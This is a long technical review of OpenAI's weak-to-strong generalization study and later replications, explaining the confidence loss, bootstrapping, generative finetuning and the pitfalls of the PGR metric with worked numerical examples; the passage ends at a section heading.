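A short instruction might be enough to get a large model to do a task it is already capable of doing. Burns and colleagues tested this on seven of the language tasks, covering science questions, reading comprehension, social situations and ethics. In zero-shot prompting, the model receives only task instructions, such as to respond with 1 if an answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In five-shot prompting, it also receives five labeled examples. Neither method changes the model's parameters.

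OpenAI's researchers first used correct labels for both the prompts and the finetuning. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but improved sharply near the top of the range. For the largest models, five-shot prompting was competitive with finetuning on many tasks.

The researchers then replaced the labels in the five prompt examples with a weak supervisor's. This lowered the scores, though better supervisors gave better results, as in finetuning. Smaller students did much worse with these prompts than with naive finetuning on weak labels, while the largest students did about as well or better. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally beat prompting.

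This affects how much of the best language results can be attributed to the weak labels. A GPT-4 student may score well partly because almost any method can easily get GPT-4 to do the task, including a prompt with five imperfect examples. The team warns that many of the tasks probably appeared in the pretraining data in some form, and suspects that this helps prompting more than finetuning. If so, prompting would work less well on tasks that were new to the model.

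Anthropic kept the comparison in its 2026 study, using both training on weak labels and zero-shot prompting as baselines. The student had only 4 billion parameters, and the prompt was carefully optimized.

### Which results needed the largest models?

EleutherAI roughly converted compute to parameters to place downloadable models on OpenAI's curves. It assumed that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a model with a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute would have about 20 billion parameters, and one with a hundredth would have about 200 billion. The conversion probably ranks recent small models too low, because their developers train them on far more text per parameter.

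The basic effect clearly does not need models of that size. In the appendix experiment on images, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise classifiers built on two newer public models. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. One student reached 60.7% (a PGR of 58%) and the other reached 64.2% (a PGR of 42%). The second student gained more accuracy but had a lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher.

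For the language-model results, the answer varies:

| Result with naive finetuning or prompting | Could small models have shown it? |
|---|---|
| Students beat their supervisors | Yes, at almost all sizes |
| PGR rises with student size on language tasks | Probably the direction, but not the level that the largest students reached |
| PGR stays above 20% at the widest gaps on language tasks | No, this needed both ends of the range |
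| PGR falls with student size in chess | Probably, with several students that had all seen chess games |
| PGR is about 10% on preference data | Yes, since it was low even for small gaps, but the data are private |
| Students overfit within one pass | Yes, if the supervisor is much weaker than the student |
| Agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy | Yes, at all sizes |
| Agreement falls as students grow | Probably, with a series of students |
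| Few-shot prompting rivals finetuning | No, only the largest models showed this |

The entries marked "probably" depend on how far a trend extends. From a short series of small models, researchers can see which way PGR is moving, but not whether it will level off or reverse in a student a thousand times larger. Burns and colleagues list as an open question whether researchers can reliably extrapolate these results across many orders of magnitude.

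## Which methods improved the results, and at what model sizes?

Burns and colleagues found three ways to improve on naive finetuning, but none worked in every setting. The confidence loss helped on language tasks when the student model was large. Bootstrapping helped mainly on chess puzzles and requires a series of models. Generative finetuning helped on preference data and requires neither a large student nor a series of models.

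### How the confidence loss works

The confidence loss mixes the student's own answer into each weak label:

training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own prediction, rounded to 0 or 1

The weak label and the student's prediction are both probabilities of "yes". The weight α determines how much of the target comes from the student, and at α = 0 the method is the same as naive finetuning.

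Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Under naive finetuning the target is 0.3, so training pushes the student toward "no". At α = 0.5 the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student can still answer "yes" but becomes less confident. At α = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, slightly above 0.8. Only this setting makes the student more confident in "yes" despite the supervisor's disagreement.

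The table gives the targets for the same student with three different weak labels.

| Weak label | Naive finetuning | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.825 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.925 |

The first row shows how much the choice of α matters. If the supervisor is certain the answer is "no" and the student answers "yes", training at α = 0.5 moves the student's probability of "yes" toward 0.5, where it is undecided. At α = 0.75, the probability moves only to 0.75, so the student still answers "yes".

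For each batch of 32 examples, the team sets the rounding cutoff at the median of the student's predictions rather than at 0.5, so that exactly half round up to 1. If the median were 0.85, the student's 0.8 would round to 0 instead of 1. The rule suits these datasets because about half of the correct answers are "yes". Without it, a student that leaned toward "yes" could keep reinforcing that tendency. Burns and colleagues report that the rule made little difference for most models and datasets but helped significantly in a few cases. They also say it is only practical for tasks with a small number of possible answers, so it would not apply directly to written answers.

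The weight α rises steadily from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training. This presumably gives the student time to learn what the task is from the weak labels before its own predictions count for much. The maximum is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest.

### Large students gained and small ones lost slightly

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets the student came close to its ceiling even when the supervisor was one of the smallest. But smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than with naive finetuning. The loss also helped little, or made results somewhat worse, when supervisor and student were close in size, and on datasets where larger models did worse even with correct labels.

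This reversal is the study's strongest evidence that scale mattered. Researchers could probably have found the direction of most trends in naive finetuning using only small models. But the confidence loss slightly lowered small students' accuracy, so researchers who had only small students might reasonably have abandoned the method.

A likely explanation is that small students are less often right when they disagree with their supervisors. Suppose a supervisor answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A small student gets 62 right and disagrees with the supervisor on 10. It is right on 6 of those and wrong on 4, so making it more confident in its disagreements strengthens 4 mistakes along with 6 corrections. A large student gets 75 right and disagrees on 25, and it is right on 20 of those and wrong on 5. The prompting results fit this explanation, since the largest models could already do many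 of the tasks after reading a few examples.

The confidence loss made the student agree less with its supervisor, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its supervisor's. The loss also reduced overfitting. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, stopping training at the ideal point would have added only about 5 percentage points of PGR with the loss, compared with 15 under naive finetuning.

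However, the largest students also trained with a higher α (0.75), and in the example above α determines whether the student becomes more or less confident. Part of their gain could therefore come from this setting rather than their size. The higher α might have made small students even worse, but this comparison can't show that. Training students of every size at both settings would separate the effects of size and α.

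The team developed the confidence loss on models smaller than GPT-4, so it probably starts to help somewhere below GPT-4's size, though well above that of the smallest students. EleutherAI found only weak evidence of a benefit with models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters, which fall roughly where OpenAI's plot shows little effect.

Some theory supports the idea that confidence helps. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) shows that gains from weak labels are greater when the student's predictions have lower entropy, meaning it spreads less probability over alternative answers. It also proves that, in a simple regression model, a large enough student meets a condition that guarantees a gain over its supervisor. Neither result by itself explains why the confidence loss hurt small students.

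The confidence loss requires only one supervisor and one sufficiently strong student, but OpenAI had to test models across a range of sizes to discover that the loss's effect depends on size.

### How good was the best GPT-4 student?

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4 trained with the confidence loss and a GPT-2-level supervisor can reach "close to GPT-3.5-level performance" on language tasks. OpenAI's announcement uses the same phrase near the top, but in its results section Burns and colleagues write that the GPT-4 student "typically performs somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5".

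The two descriptions are compatible if the student usually performs near the upper end of that range. The second is safer to quote because it describes the typical result, while the abstract describes what the method can achieve. Both compare accuracy on yes-or-no questions, so neither means that the student could write or program as well as GPT-3.5.

A student with a PGR of nearly 80% has recovered most of the accuracy gap, but it can still perform like a model from an earlier generation, because the last few points of accuracy may take much more compute.

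### When mistakes are easy to copy

The confidence loss works only if the student's predictions differ from its supervisor's in useful ways. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case in which imitating the supervisor was trivial. They added the weak label to every question as an opinion (for example, "I think this is correct") and asked the student for its own answer.

Almost all of the benefit disappeared. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with naive finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The 0.046 has an error margin of 0.108, so the true value could easily be zero, although the confidence loss still helped on several individual tasks. Making a student more confident in its answers doesn't help if it has learned to repeat the supervisor's.

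In a milder version, the team simulated supervisors that had the same accuracy but made different kinds of mistakes. One mislabeled the longest examples, and another made its mistakes at random. PGR varied greatly between them, and students learned the mistakes on long examples much faster than they learned a real weak model's mistakes. The confidence loss could still help when the mistakes were fairly easy to learn. So how well the loss works depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes as well as the student's size.

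### Bootstrapping through intermediate sizes

In bootstrapping, the weak supervisor labels examples for a somewhat larger model, which then labels new examples for the next larger one, and so on up to the final student. Alignment researchers had long proposed a similar approach for superhuman AI, in which people would first align a slightly superhuman system and then use it to help align a more capable one.

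Bootstrapping was promising for chess because PGR there was highest when supervisor and student were close in size. The team placed two intermediate models between each supervisor and the final student, and used 50,000 new puzzles for each step. With bootstrapping, accuracy kept rising as the students grew instead of leveling off, and the largest students gained the most.

In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward models. Burns and colleagues suggest this is because PGR on those tasks did not fall as the gap between supervisor and student widened, so there was less reason to take small steps.

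That explanation seems incomplete. Suppose a supervisor scores 20% and three larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If every student recovers 40% of the gap between its supervisor and its own ceiling, a single step to the largest model gives 44%, while three steps give 28%, then about 41%, then about 56%. Smaller steps produce a better result even though PGR doesn't depend on the size of the gap. If bootstrapping brings no benefit, the later steps must recover a smaller share of the gap than the first, perhaps because the intermediate models pass on mistakes they learned from the original supervisor. For the reward models, measurement noise could also explain the lack of benefit, since students gained only about one point of accuracy to begin with. The 2024 version of the paper suggests checking whether bootstrapping leads to "model collapse", a decline that can occur when models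 train repeatedly on the output of other models.

OpenAI's version of bootstrapping needs four models of increasing size, but the largest doesn't have to be a frontier model. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), an intermediate open-weight model improved generalization when the final student was Mistral-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters.

Outsiders can bootstrap even with closed models if the developer sells finetuning as a service. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) used a weak model to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then trained GPT-4o mini. The extra step partly protected the final student's accuracy, but the weak model's answers still damaged it too much.

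The same researchers could not use the confidence loss on these models, because it requires changing the training loss and OpenAI does not give outsiders the parameters. They used a rough equivalent, training the strong model on two answers to each question, one from the weak model and one of its own. This improved accuracy but made the strong model worse at picking up the style it was supposed to learn from the weak model. A downloadable model can therefore be more useful for the confidence loss than a stronger one behind a paid interface.

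More recent evidence on bootstrapping suggests the opposite. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested chains of models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and learns from the probabilities a teacher assigns to them. The smallest model first improved through reinforcement learning and then taught the larger ones, either directly or through intermediate sizes.

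Every chain did slightly worse than direct teaching. The best 14-billion-parameter student scored 76.8% when taught through a chain and 77.7% when taught directly, and the 3-billion-parameter student scored 60.4% and 61.4%. Longer chains scored slightly lower than shorter ones. The paper describes this as a reversal of OpenAI's result, but the differences are only about one point, the training method was different, and OpenAI saw a clear gain only on chess. The experiment still makes it harder to treat bootstrapping as a generally useful method.

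### Generative finetuning on preference data

According to Burns and colleagues, the confidence loss did not work on ChatGPT's preference data, but generative finetuning helped. This method continues the base model's ordinary next-token training on text related to the task before the student sees any weak labels.

The aim is to make the relevant distinction more prominent inside the model, so that it is easier to elicit with weak labels. Earlier researchers found that a language model trained on online reviews developed a clear internal representation of whether a review was positive. Similarly, training a base model on many conversations with an assistant may make it easier to teach the model to tell good replies from bad ones.

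For this stage, the team reused the conversations from its preference data, including the replies people ranked worst, but left out the rankings. The student therefore learned what such conversations look like but not which replies people preferred. The team then trained it on the weak labels as before.

The extra stage also improved models trained on correct labels, so Burns and colleagues gave the ceiling models the same treatment. PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points against this higher ceiling. With the addition of ideal stopping, which is not available in practice, PGR reached about 30 to 40%, roughly in line with the language and chess results.

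People or stronger models wrote some of the replies, so a student that trains on this text may pick up abilities that a weak supervisor could not have provided. The team suggests collecting replies only from weaker models in future. In the main comparison, only the student went through the extra stage, so part of the gain might have come from that difference. But PGR still improved in a further test in which supervisors went through the stage too.

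Generative finetuning doesn't require a series of models or a very large model. The largest students plotted for this experiment used about a hundredth of GPT-4's compute. It also uses the ordinary pretraining loss, so outsiders can apply it to public preference data without a new training technique.

### Methods that failed

Burns and colleagues also tried established techniques, but most did no better than naive finetuning. Several were meant to keep the student closer to its pretrained state. Low-rank finetuning (LoRA), which restricts how much training can change each layer, did not help at any of the strengths they tried. Stronger weight regularization, which discourages large parameters, and training a linear probe before the full model did not help either.

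Four methods made no difference: averaging the student's parameters over the course of training, using a loss function designed for noisy labels, adding random errors to the weak labels, and training the student to answer rephrased questions consistently. A variant of the confidence loss that multiplied the two models' probabilities beat naive finetuning on two language tasks, but by less than the main version did. The variant does not depend on the other examples in a batch, so the team thought it might be easier to adapt to tasks with written answers.

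These experiments were preliminary, and the team did not tune each method carefully. Regularization could also matter more for future student models that are better at imitating their supervisors.

Filtering out doubtful labels had more mixed results. The team kept only the 5 to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but the benefit was gone at 70 to 80%. The supervisor's confidence was usually a good guide to whether a label was correct, so the problem may have been that filtering left fewer and probably easier examples.

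A more sophisticated filter can do much better. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate function to decide which weak labels to keep. In several settings, students trained on the kept labels matched or beat students trained on correct labels. On chess puzzles, the filter also favored easier examples. Choosing equally easy puzzles without the filter reproduced part of the gain for students with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but difficulty did not explain the improvement for larger students.

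## What happened when others repeated the experiment with open-weight models?

Researchers outside OpenAI have reproduced the basic effect with models that anyone can download. The confidence loss made little difference in their language experiments, but the gap in training compute between their supervisors and students was much smaller than the gap between OpenAI's weakest supervisors and GPT-4.

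### What OpenAI released

Burns and colleagues released code for running the experiment on public models when they announced the study in December 2023. The code covers the yes-or-no language tasks and the image experiment, and it includes the confidence loss. Its sample command uses GPT-2 medium as the supervisor and GPT-2 large as the student, although the study itself did not use the actual GPT-2 models.

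Burns and colleagues warn in the code's instructions that the code is not well tested and that its settings differ from those in the paper. In their experience, it gives qualitatively similar results "when using large model size gaps and multiple seeds". A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, so repeating a run with several seeds shows how much of the result is luck.

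OpenAI also launched a $10 million grants program for graduate students, academics and other researchers working on aligning superhuman AI. It said it was especially keen to fund work on weak-to-strong generalization.

Repeating the experiment at small scale cost little. One hobbyist rented a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, changed one line of the code to work with newer software, and ran the experiment on the two smallest GPT-2 models. Trained on correct labels, GPT-2 scored 65.0% and GPT-2 medium scored 69.9%. When GPT-2 medium was trained on GPT-2's labels instead, it scored 65.5%, a PGR of about 10%.

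That run shows that the code works, but not that the student really beat its supervisor. The gain was half a percentage point, and on a test of 1,000 questions, luck alone would typically move a score of 65% by about 1.5 points. The instructions recommend a large gap between the models and repeated runs with different seeds, but GPT-2 medium is only about three times as large as GPT-2, and this was a single run.

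### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI replicated the study much more thoroughly, using code based partly on what Burns and colleagues had released. The supervisor was Alibaba's half-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 0.5B, and the student was Meta's Llama 3 8B. The researchers finetuned both with rank-8 LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. At two bytes per parameter, the student's weights take about 16 gigabytes, so the hobbyist's card could probably have run this experiment too.

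The team trained the models for three passes over the data and stopped training the student when its predictions best matched held-out weak labels. The 25 tasks came from OpenAI's 22 language datasets, with SciQ used both with and without a supporting passage, and two other datasets.

On four of these, all three models were almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. One of the four was OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions. Surprisingly, a half-billion-parameter model answered these almost perfectly, so the yes-or-no version may have contained some clue to the answers. On each of the remaining 21 datasets, the student beat its supervisor.

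EleutherAI measured performance with ROC AUC instead of accuracy, so its PGR values are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen "yes" example higher than a randomly chosen "no" example. It depends only on how the model ranks the examples, whereas accuracy also depends on the cutoff between yes and no.

The standard setup also included the confidence loss, at α = 0.5, so the result on all 21 datasets is not strictly for naive finetuning. This probably matters little, because EleutherAI found no convincing difference between finetuning with the confidence loss and without it.

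### Methods that did not help

EleutherAI tried several ways to get more out of the student, with mostly negative results.

One method the team tried was to let the student correct its own training data. If the student is more accurate than the weak labels, its predictions should make better labels for a fresh copy of the same model. A copy that imitated those labels perfectly would do no worse than the first student. The team relabeled the data twice this way and found no consistent improvement.

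Two other methods changed the loss. The first was a version of the confidence loss that mixed in the student's prediction as a probability, without first rounding it to 0 or 1. The second trained the student only on examples it was still unsure about. Neither was convincingly better than naive finetuning.

In the remaining experiments, the team trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the weak labels from the student's activations before finetuning. The researchers thought a probe might learn the most prominent distinction inside the model without learning the supervisor's more complicated mistakes. They tried using the probes' answers directly, replacing the weak labels with them, and using them to discard the 10% of labels that looked most doubtful. All three methods did poorly overall, although they occasionally beat the ordinary student on a particular dataset.

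EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. That would explain why so many different methods failed. A shared weakness in the methods would also explain it, as most of them relied on the student's own predictions or activations to correct the labels. EleutherAI also warns that the negative results may not hold for larger models.

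The confidence loss came closest to an improvement, beating naive finetuning on 16 of the 21 datasets. But the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level in either of EleutherAI's two tests, with p = 0.135 for a test of the average difference and p = 0.079 for a test based on the ranking of the differences.

Counting only wins makes the confidence loss look better. If each dataset were a coin toss, a given method would win at least 16 of 21 only about 1.3% of the time, though this figure somewhat overstates the evidence because some of the datasets are closely related. EleutherAI's tests also account for the size of each difference. Together, the win count and the tests suggest that the confidence loss usually won by a little and sometimes lost by more.

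### Was the student too small for the confidence loss?

EleutherAI had expected a weak effect, because its two models fell in a region of OpenAI's plot where the confidence loss made little difference. But it had placed them there by assuming that compute grows with the square of the parameter count, and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more text than that assumption implies.

A rough calculation from training tokens gives a very different answer. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. The token count for Qwen1.5 0.5B is less certain, but 1 to 5 trillion is plausible for a small model of its time, which gives 3 × 10²¹ to 1.5 × 10²² FLOPs.

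| | EleutherAI's assumption | Calculated from training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Student's share of GPT-4's compute | 1/62,500 | 1/28 |
| Supervisor's share of GPT-4's compute | 1/16,000,000 | 1/6,700 to 1/1,300 |
| Student's compute divided by supervisor's | 256 | 48 to 240 |

EleutherAI placed the supervisor at the very bottom of OpenAI's compute range and the student among the smaller models. The recalculation moves both far up that range but changes the gap between them fairly little. It puts the student's compute within a factor of 30 of GPT-4's, and the supervisor's at over a thousand times that of OpenAI's smallest model.

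This undermines the explanation that the student was too small, but the weak effect is consistent with OpenAI's results. Burns and colleagues saw the largest gains when a very weak model supervised a very strong one, and little or no gain when the two were close in strength. EleutherAI's models were about two orders of magnitude apart, compared with seven for OpenAI's widest pair. EleutherAI also used α = 0.5, while OpenAI used 0.75 for its largest students.

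However, the recalculation probably places Llama 3 8B too high, because training a small model on a huge amount of text uses compute inefficiently if the only goal is ability. A model in OpenAI's family with the same compute was probably larger and trained on less text, and may have been more capable. The student's real position is likely between the two estimates.

### The Pythia grid

EleutherAI tested one pair of models on many datasets, while *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 pairs on a few. The pairs were every combination of a smaller supervisor and a larger student from six Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One of the datasets was QuaRTz, which has two-option questions about how one quantity affects another. The models trained for five passes over the training data, and the scores are averages over three runs.

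In nine of the 15 pairs, the supervisor had 70 or 160 million parameters and did no better than guessing on QuaRTz, so its labels were close to random and the students learned almost nothing from them. Only the other six pairs provide much evidence about weak-to-strong generalization.

Agrawal and colleagues divided the data in two ways. In the random split, the supervisor and student trained on similar questions. In the easy-hard split, the supervisor trained on easy questions and then labeled hard ones for the student. The table gives the average accuracy of the supervisor, student and ceiling under naive finetuning, and the PGR calculated from those averages.

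| Supervisor → student | Random split: supervisor / student / ceiling | PGR | Easy-hard split: supervisor / student / ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M → 1B | 59.3 / 56.2 / 63.4 | −75% | 51.1 / 50.7 / 55.9 | −7% |
| 410M → 1.4B | 59.7 / 56.3 / 68.8 | −36% | 51.1 / 53.7 / 65.4 | 18% |
| 410M → 2.8B | 58.3 / 55.7 / 73.4 | −17% | 51.0 / 54.5 / 70.2 | 18% |
| 1B → 1.4B | 62.0 / 58.9 / 68.6 | −46% | 54.5 / 56.8 / 66.7 | 19% |
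| 1B → 2.8B | 62.1 / 61.5 / 73.3 | −5% | 54.1 / 58.1 / 73.1 | 21% |
| 1.4B → 2.8B | 69.6 / 67.9 / 73.8 | −41% | 59.7 / 62.5 / 73.2 | 21% |

In the random split, all six students did worse than their supervisors, though for the last two pairs the difference is within the noise. This looks like a failure to replicate OpenAI's most basic finding. In the easy-hard split, which should be more difficult, five of the six students beat their supervisors.

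The accuracy of the weak labels may explain much of this contrast. In the random split, the supervisors did better on the test questions than on the questions they labeled. The 410-million-parameter model, for example, scored about 59% on the test, but only about 56% of its labels were correct. In the easy-hard split, the labels were usually about as accurate as the supervisor's test answers, or more accurate.

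Across both splits, 10 of the 12 students scored higher on the test than the accuracy of the labels they had learned from. The comparison isn't clean, because the labels and the test cover different questions. But it suggests that the negative PGRs partly reflect how the questions were divided, and not only a failure of the students.

The training method may also have contributed. OpenAI's students made at most two passes over the language data and learned from the supervisor's probabilities. The Pythia students made five passes, which gave them more opportunity to copy the supervisor's mistakes, and learned only from its chosen answers, which didn't show where it was unsure.

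In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal and colleagues mainly tried to improve the supervisor. They trained several weak models in turn, each concentrating on what the previous ones had got wrong, and combined their predictions. In the random split, this raised the student's accuracy in all six pairs, by 0.2 to 3.3 points. But the combined supervisors usually improved too, and only one of the six students beat its supervisor.

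They also tested newer models, with Qwen2.5-3B supervising Qwen2.5-7B. The student outscored a single supervisor by 1.2 to 3.7 points on all three datasets in the random split, but it had trained on the supervisor's correctly labeled examples as well as on the weak labels. A student trained only on the correctly labeled examples did nearly as well. The weak labels added 1.5 points on QuaRTz, 0.7 on a set of science questions, and nothing on mathematics.

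In a further experiment, Agrawal and colleagues used OpenAI's released code and settings on SciQ. Qwen-1.8B had a much higher ceiling than the largest GPT-2, although the two models are about the same size. The researchers concluded that capability is a better measure of which model is weak and which is strong than size is.

### How small gaps distort PGR

Two rows of the Pythia table show how much PGR depends on the size of the gap. In the random split, the 1-billion-parameter student of the 410-million-parameter supervisor and the 1.4-billion-parameter student of the 1-billion-parameter supervisor each scored 3.1 points below their supervisors. Their PGRs were −75% and −46%, respectively, because the gap was about 4 points for the first pair and nearly 7 for the second.

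*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports a more extreme case, in which Llama-3.2-1B supervised Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon reviews, with no shift between the training and test data. The supervisor scored 69.74% and the ceiling was 71.33%, a gap of 1.59 points. With a gap that small, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes PGR by 63 percentage points, compared with about 3 when the gap is 30 points.

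| Training method | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | 70.23% | 31% |
| Confidence loss | 70.02% | 17% |
| RAVEN, the paper's own method, with three supervisors | 70.44% | 44% |
| Bayesian combination of three supervisors | 66.29% | −218% |

The student in the last row was only about 3.5 points worse than its supervisor, despite the very negative PGR. In another experiment in the same paper, with Qwen2.5-14B as the student, the Bayesian method lowered accuracy to 7.3 points below the supervisor's, more than twice as large a drop. The PGR there was a much milder −78% because the gap was larger, at 9.3 points.

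The first three rows differ by less than half a point. These differences may be real, since the scores varied by only a few hundredths of a point between runs, but PGR makes them look much more important than they are. The same effect appears in the paper's summary of its text results with a distribution shift, where RAVEN's average advantage over the best alternative was 57% measured by PGR and 1.4% measured by accuracy.

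A small gap can also push PGR above 100%. In the SciQ experiment, GPT-2 large did better with labels from a group of GPT-2 medium models than with correct labels. Agrawal and colleagues describe this as fully achieving weak-to-strong generalization. It could also mean that the ceiling was low, or that the two scores were close enough for noise to reverse their order.

OpenAI took medians over 22 datasets, which limits the influence of such cases. Studies with only a few datasets lack that protection, so their accuracy figures are usually a better guide than their PGRs.

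### Finetuning closed models through a service

Outsiders can also finetune some closed models through a paid service, where they upload training examples and rent the resulting model. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* used OpenAI's service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on answers from much smaller open-weight models. The paper lists a gift from OpenAI among its funding.

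The student models wrote full answers instead of choosing between yes and no. In one task, the small models answered questions in the style of a pirate, and the strong student had to pick up the style without being told to. This let the researchers measure how well the student learned the intended style separately from how much it copied its supervisor's factual mistakes. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 10 for style and for content.

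Naive finetuning taught the student model the style but made the content of its answers worse. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original GPT-3.5 Turbo listed several. After training on answers from Falcon-7B, it greeted the user like a pirate and repeated the request without giving any rhymes. The student's content score fell more when the supervisor's answers were worse.

The results were similar in mathematics, where the supervisors had first trained on correct solutions. Naive finetuning failed to improve GPT-3.5 Turbo on either set of problems with any of the three supervisors, and it often made the model substantially worse.

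The researchers had more success with a method that changes the labels before training. They showed the strong model a few of the weak model's answers as examples, had it answer the remaining questions itself, and then finetuned it on its own answers. The examples conveyed the style, while the facts came from the strong model. With Llama 2 7B as the supervisor, GPT-4o mini's scores on a test of truthfulness were:

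| Method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model rewrites the answers | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Substitute for the confidence loss | 7.92 | 2.38 |

Rewriting the answers also improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's mathematics, but it did little for GPT-4o mini's.

These results do not directly contradict OpenAI's, because the two studies used different baselines. OpenAI tested whether the student beat its supervisor, while the transfer-learning researchers tested whether it beat the same strong model before any finetuning, and they argue that only the latter counts as weak-to-strong generalization. Some of OpenAI's chess students beat their supervisor but not the strong model before finetuning.

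The second test is harder for a finished assistant to pass than for a base model. GPT-3.5 Turbo could already follow instructions and solve many of the problems, so weak labels could elicit less untapped ability from it and do more damage. OpenAI started from base models, most of which did poorly on the language tasks before finetuning.

Open-weight students can pass the stricter test of improving on their own untrained score. In *Trust Functions*, OLMo2-1B supervised OLMo2-13B on SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about social situations. The supervisor scored 38.5%. The student scored 62.2% before finetuning and 67.0% after naive finetuning, with a ceiling of 70.3%. The finetuned student recovered 90% of the gap between the supervisor's score and the ceiling (its PGR), but its PGR was already 75% before finetuning. *Trust Functions* therefore measures from the untrained student's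 score, which gives 59%.

Naive finetuning improved every student in that experiment, including Qwen3-14B, which rose from 55.8% to 72.2% with a supervisor of 0.6 billion parameters. The multiple-choice format may be part of the reason, because a wrong label gives the student only one wrong choice to imitate, while a badly written answer also includes false facts and faulty reasoning.

A finetuning service lets outsiders train strong students without owning the hardware to run them. But they have to use the company's training procedure, which in this case ruled out the real confidence loss, and they can't examine the model's activations. They also can't work out how much compute went into training the student unless the company publishes its size and training data.

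### Has anyone tested the confidence loss at OpenAI's scale?

Outsiders have trained much larger students than EleutherAI's. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* includes Meditron-70B, a medical model with 70 billion parameters, as a student. The supervisor, Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on questions from Indian medical exams and then labeled questions from American ones. The supervisor scored 25.7%, about the same as guessing on four-option questions, and the ceiling was 36.4%.

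The confidence loss made almost no difference to this student, which scored 27.54% with it and 27.57% without it. It did slightly worse than naive finetuning in five of the paper's six other text-classification comparisons. But in image classification without a distribution shift, it raised PGR from 61% to 68%.

But a 70-billion-parameter student does not guarantee a wide gap in compute. Meditron-70B is built on Llama 2 70B, which used about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs to train on 2 trillion tokens. If Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on all 18 trillion tokens of its family's data, it used 5.4 × 10²² FLOPs, about a sixteenth as much. By the same calculation, Qwen2.5-14B used roughly twice as much compute as Meditron-70B, with a fifth of the parameters.

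| Supervisor → student | Gap in training compute (orders of magnitude) | Effect of the confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's smallest model → GPT-4 | 7 | Median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B → Llama 3 8B | about 2 | Better on 16 of 21 datasets, not statistically significant |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Qwen2.5-14B | about 1.5 | PGR fell from 50% to 48% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Meditron-70B | about 1.2 | PGR stayed at about 17% |

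None of these open-weight experiments tested a gap between supervisor and student close to the one at which OpenAI saw its largest gain. Shi and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter student, but it learned from written answers, to which the confidence loss does not directly apply. So these experiments neither confirm nor refute OpenAI's most striking result. They show only that the confidence loss does little when supervisor and student are within about two orders of magnitude of each other, as Burns and colleagues had reported.

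EleutherAI could have tested a wider gap in training compute without a larger student or more hardware. Replacing Llama 3 8B's supervisor with the smallest Cerebras-GPT would have made the gap about 5.7 orders of magnitude. The difficulty would be finding tasks on which such a small supervisor does better than guessing. Pythia 160M did not on QuaRTz, but GPT-2, which is smaller, reached 65% in the hobbyist's run. If the confidence loss still made no difference with the wider gap, the student's size could still be the reason, since Llama 3 8B was trained with about 1/28 of GPT-4's compute.

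## What did open-weight pairs and theory show that OpenAI's series could not?

OpenAI's models shared their pretraining data and general architecture, so Burns and colleagues could study the effect of size but not what happens when the supervisor and student learned from different data. Outside researchers with open-weight models could pair a supervisor from one model family with a student from another. They could also finetune one model at many stages of its pretraining, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with its closed series. Theorists could study weak-to-strong generalization without using large models.

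Some of this work might explain OpenAI's results, by identifying a cause that was present in its experiment and predicts what it measured. The rest proves or demonstrates only that a student can beat its supervisor under certain conditions, which OpenAI's experiment may not have met.

### One student, 28 supervisors

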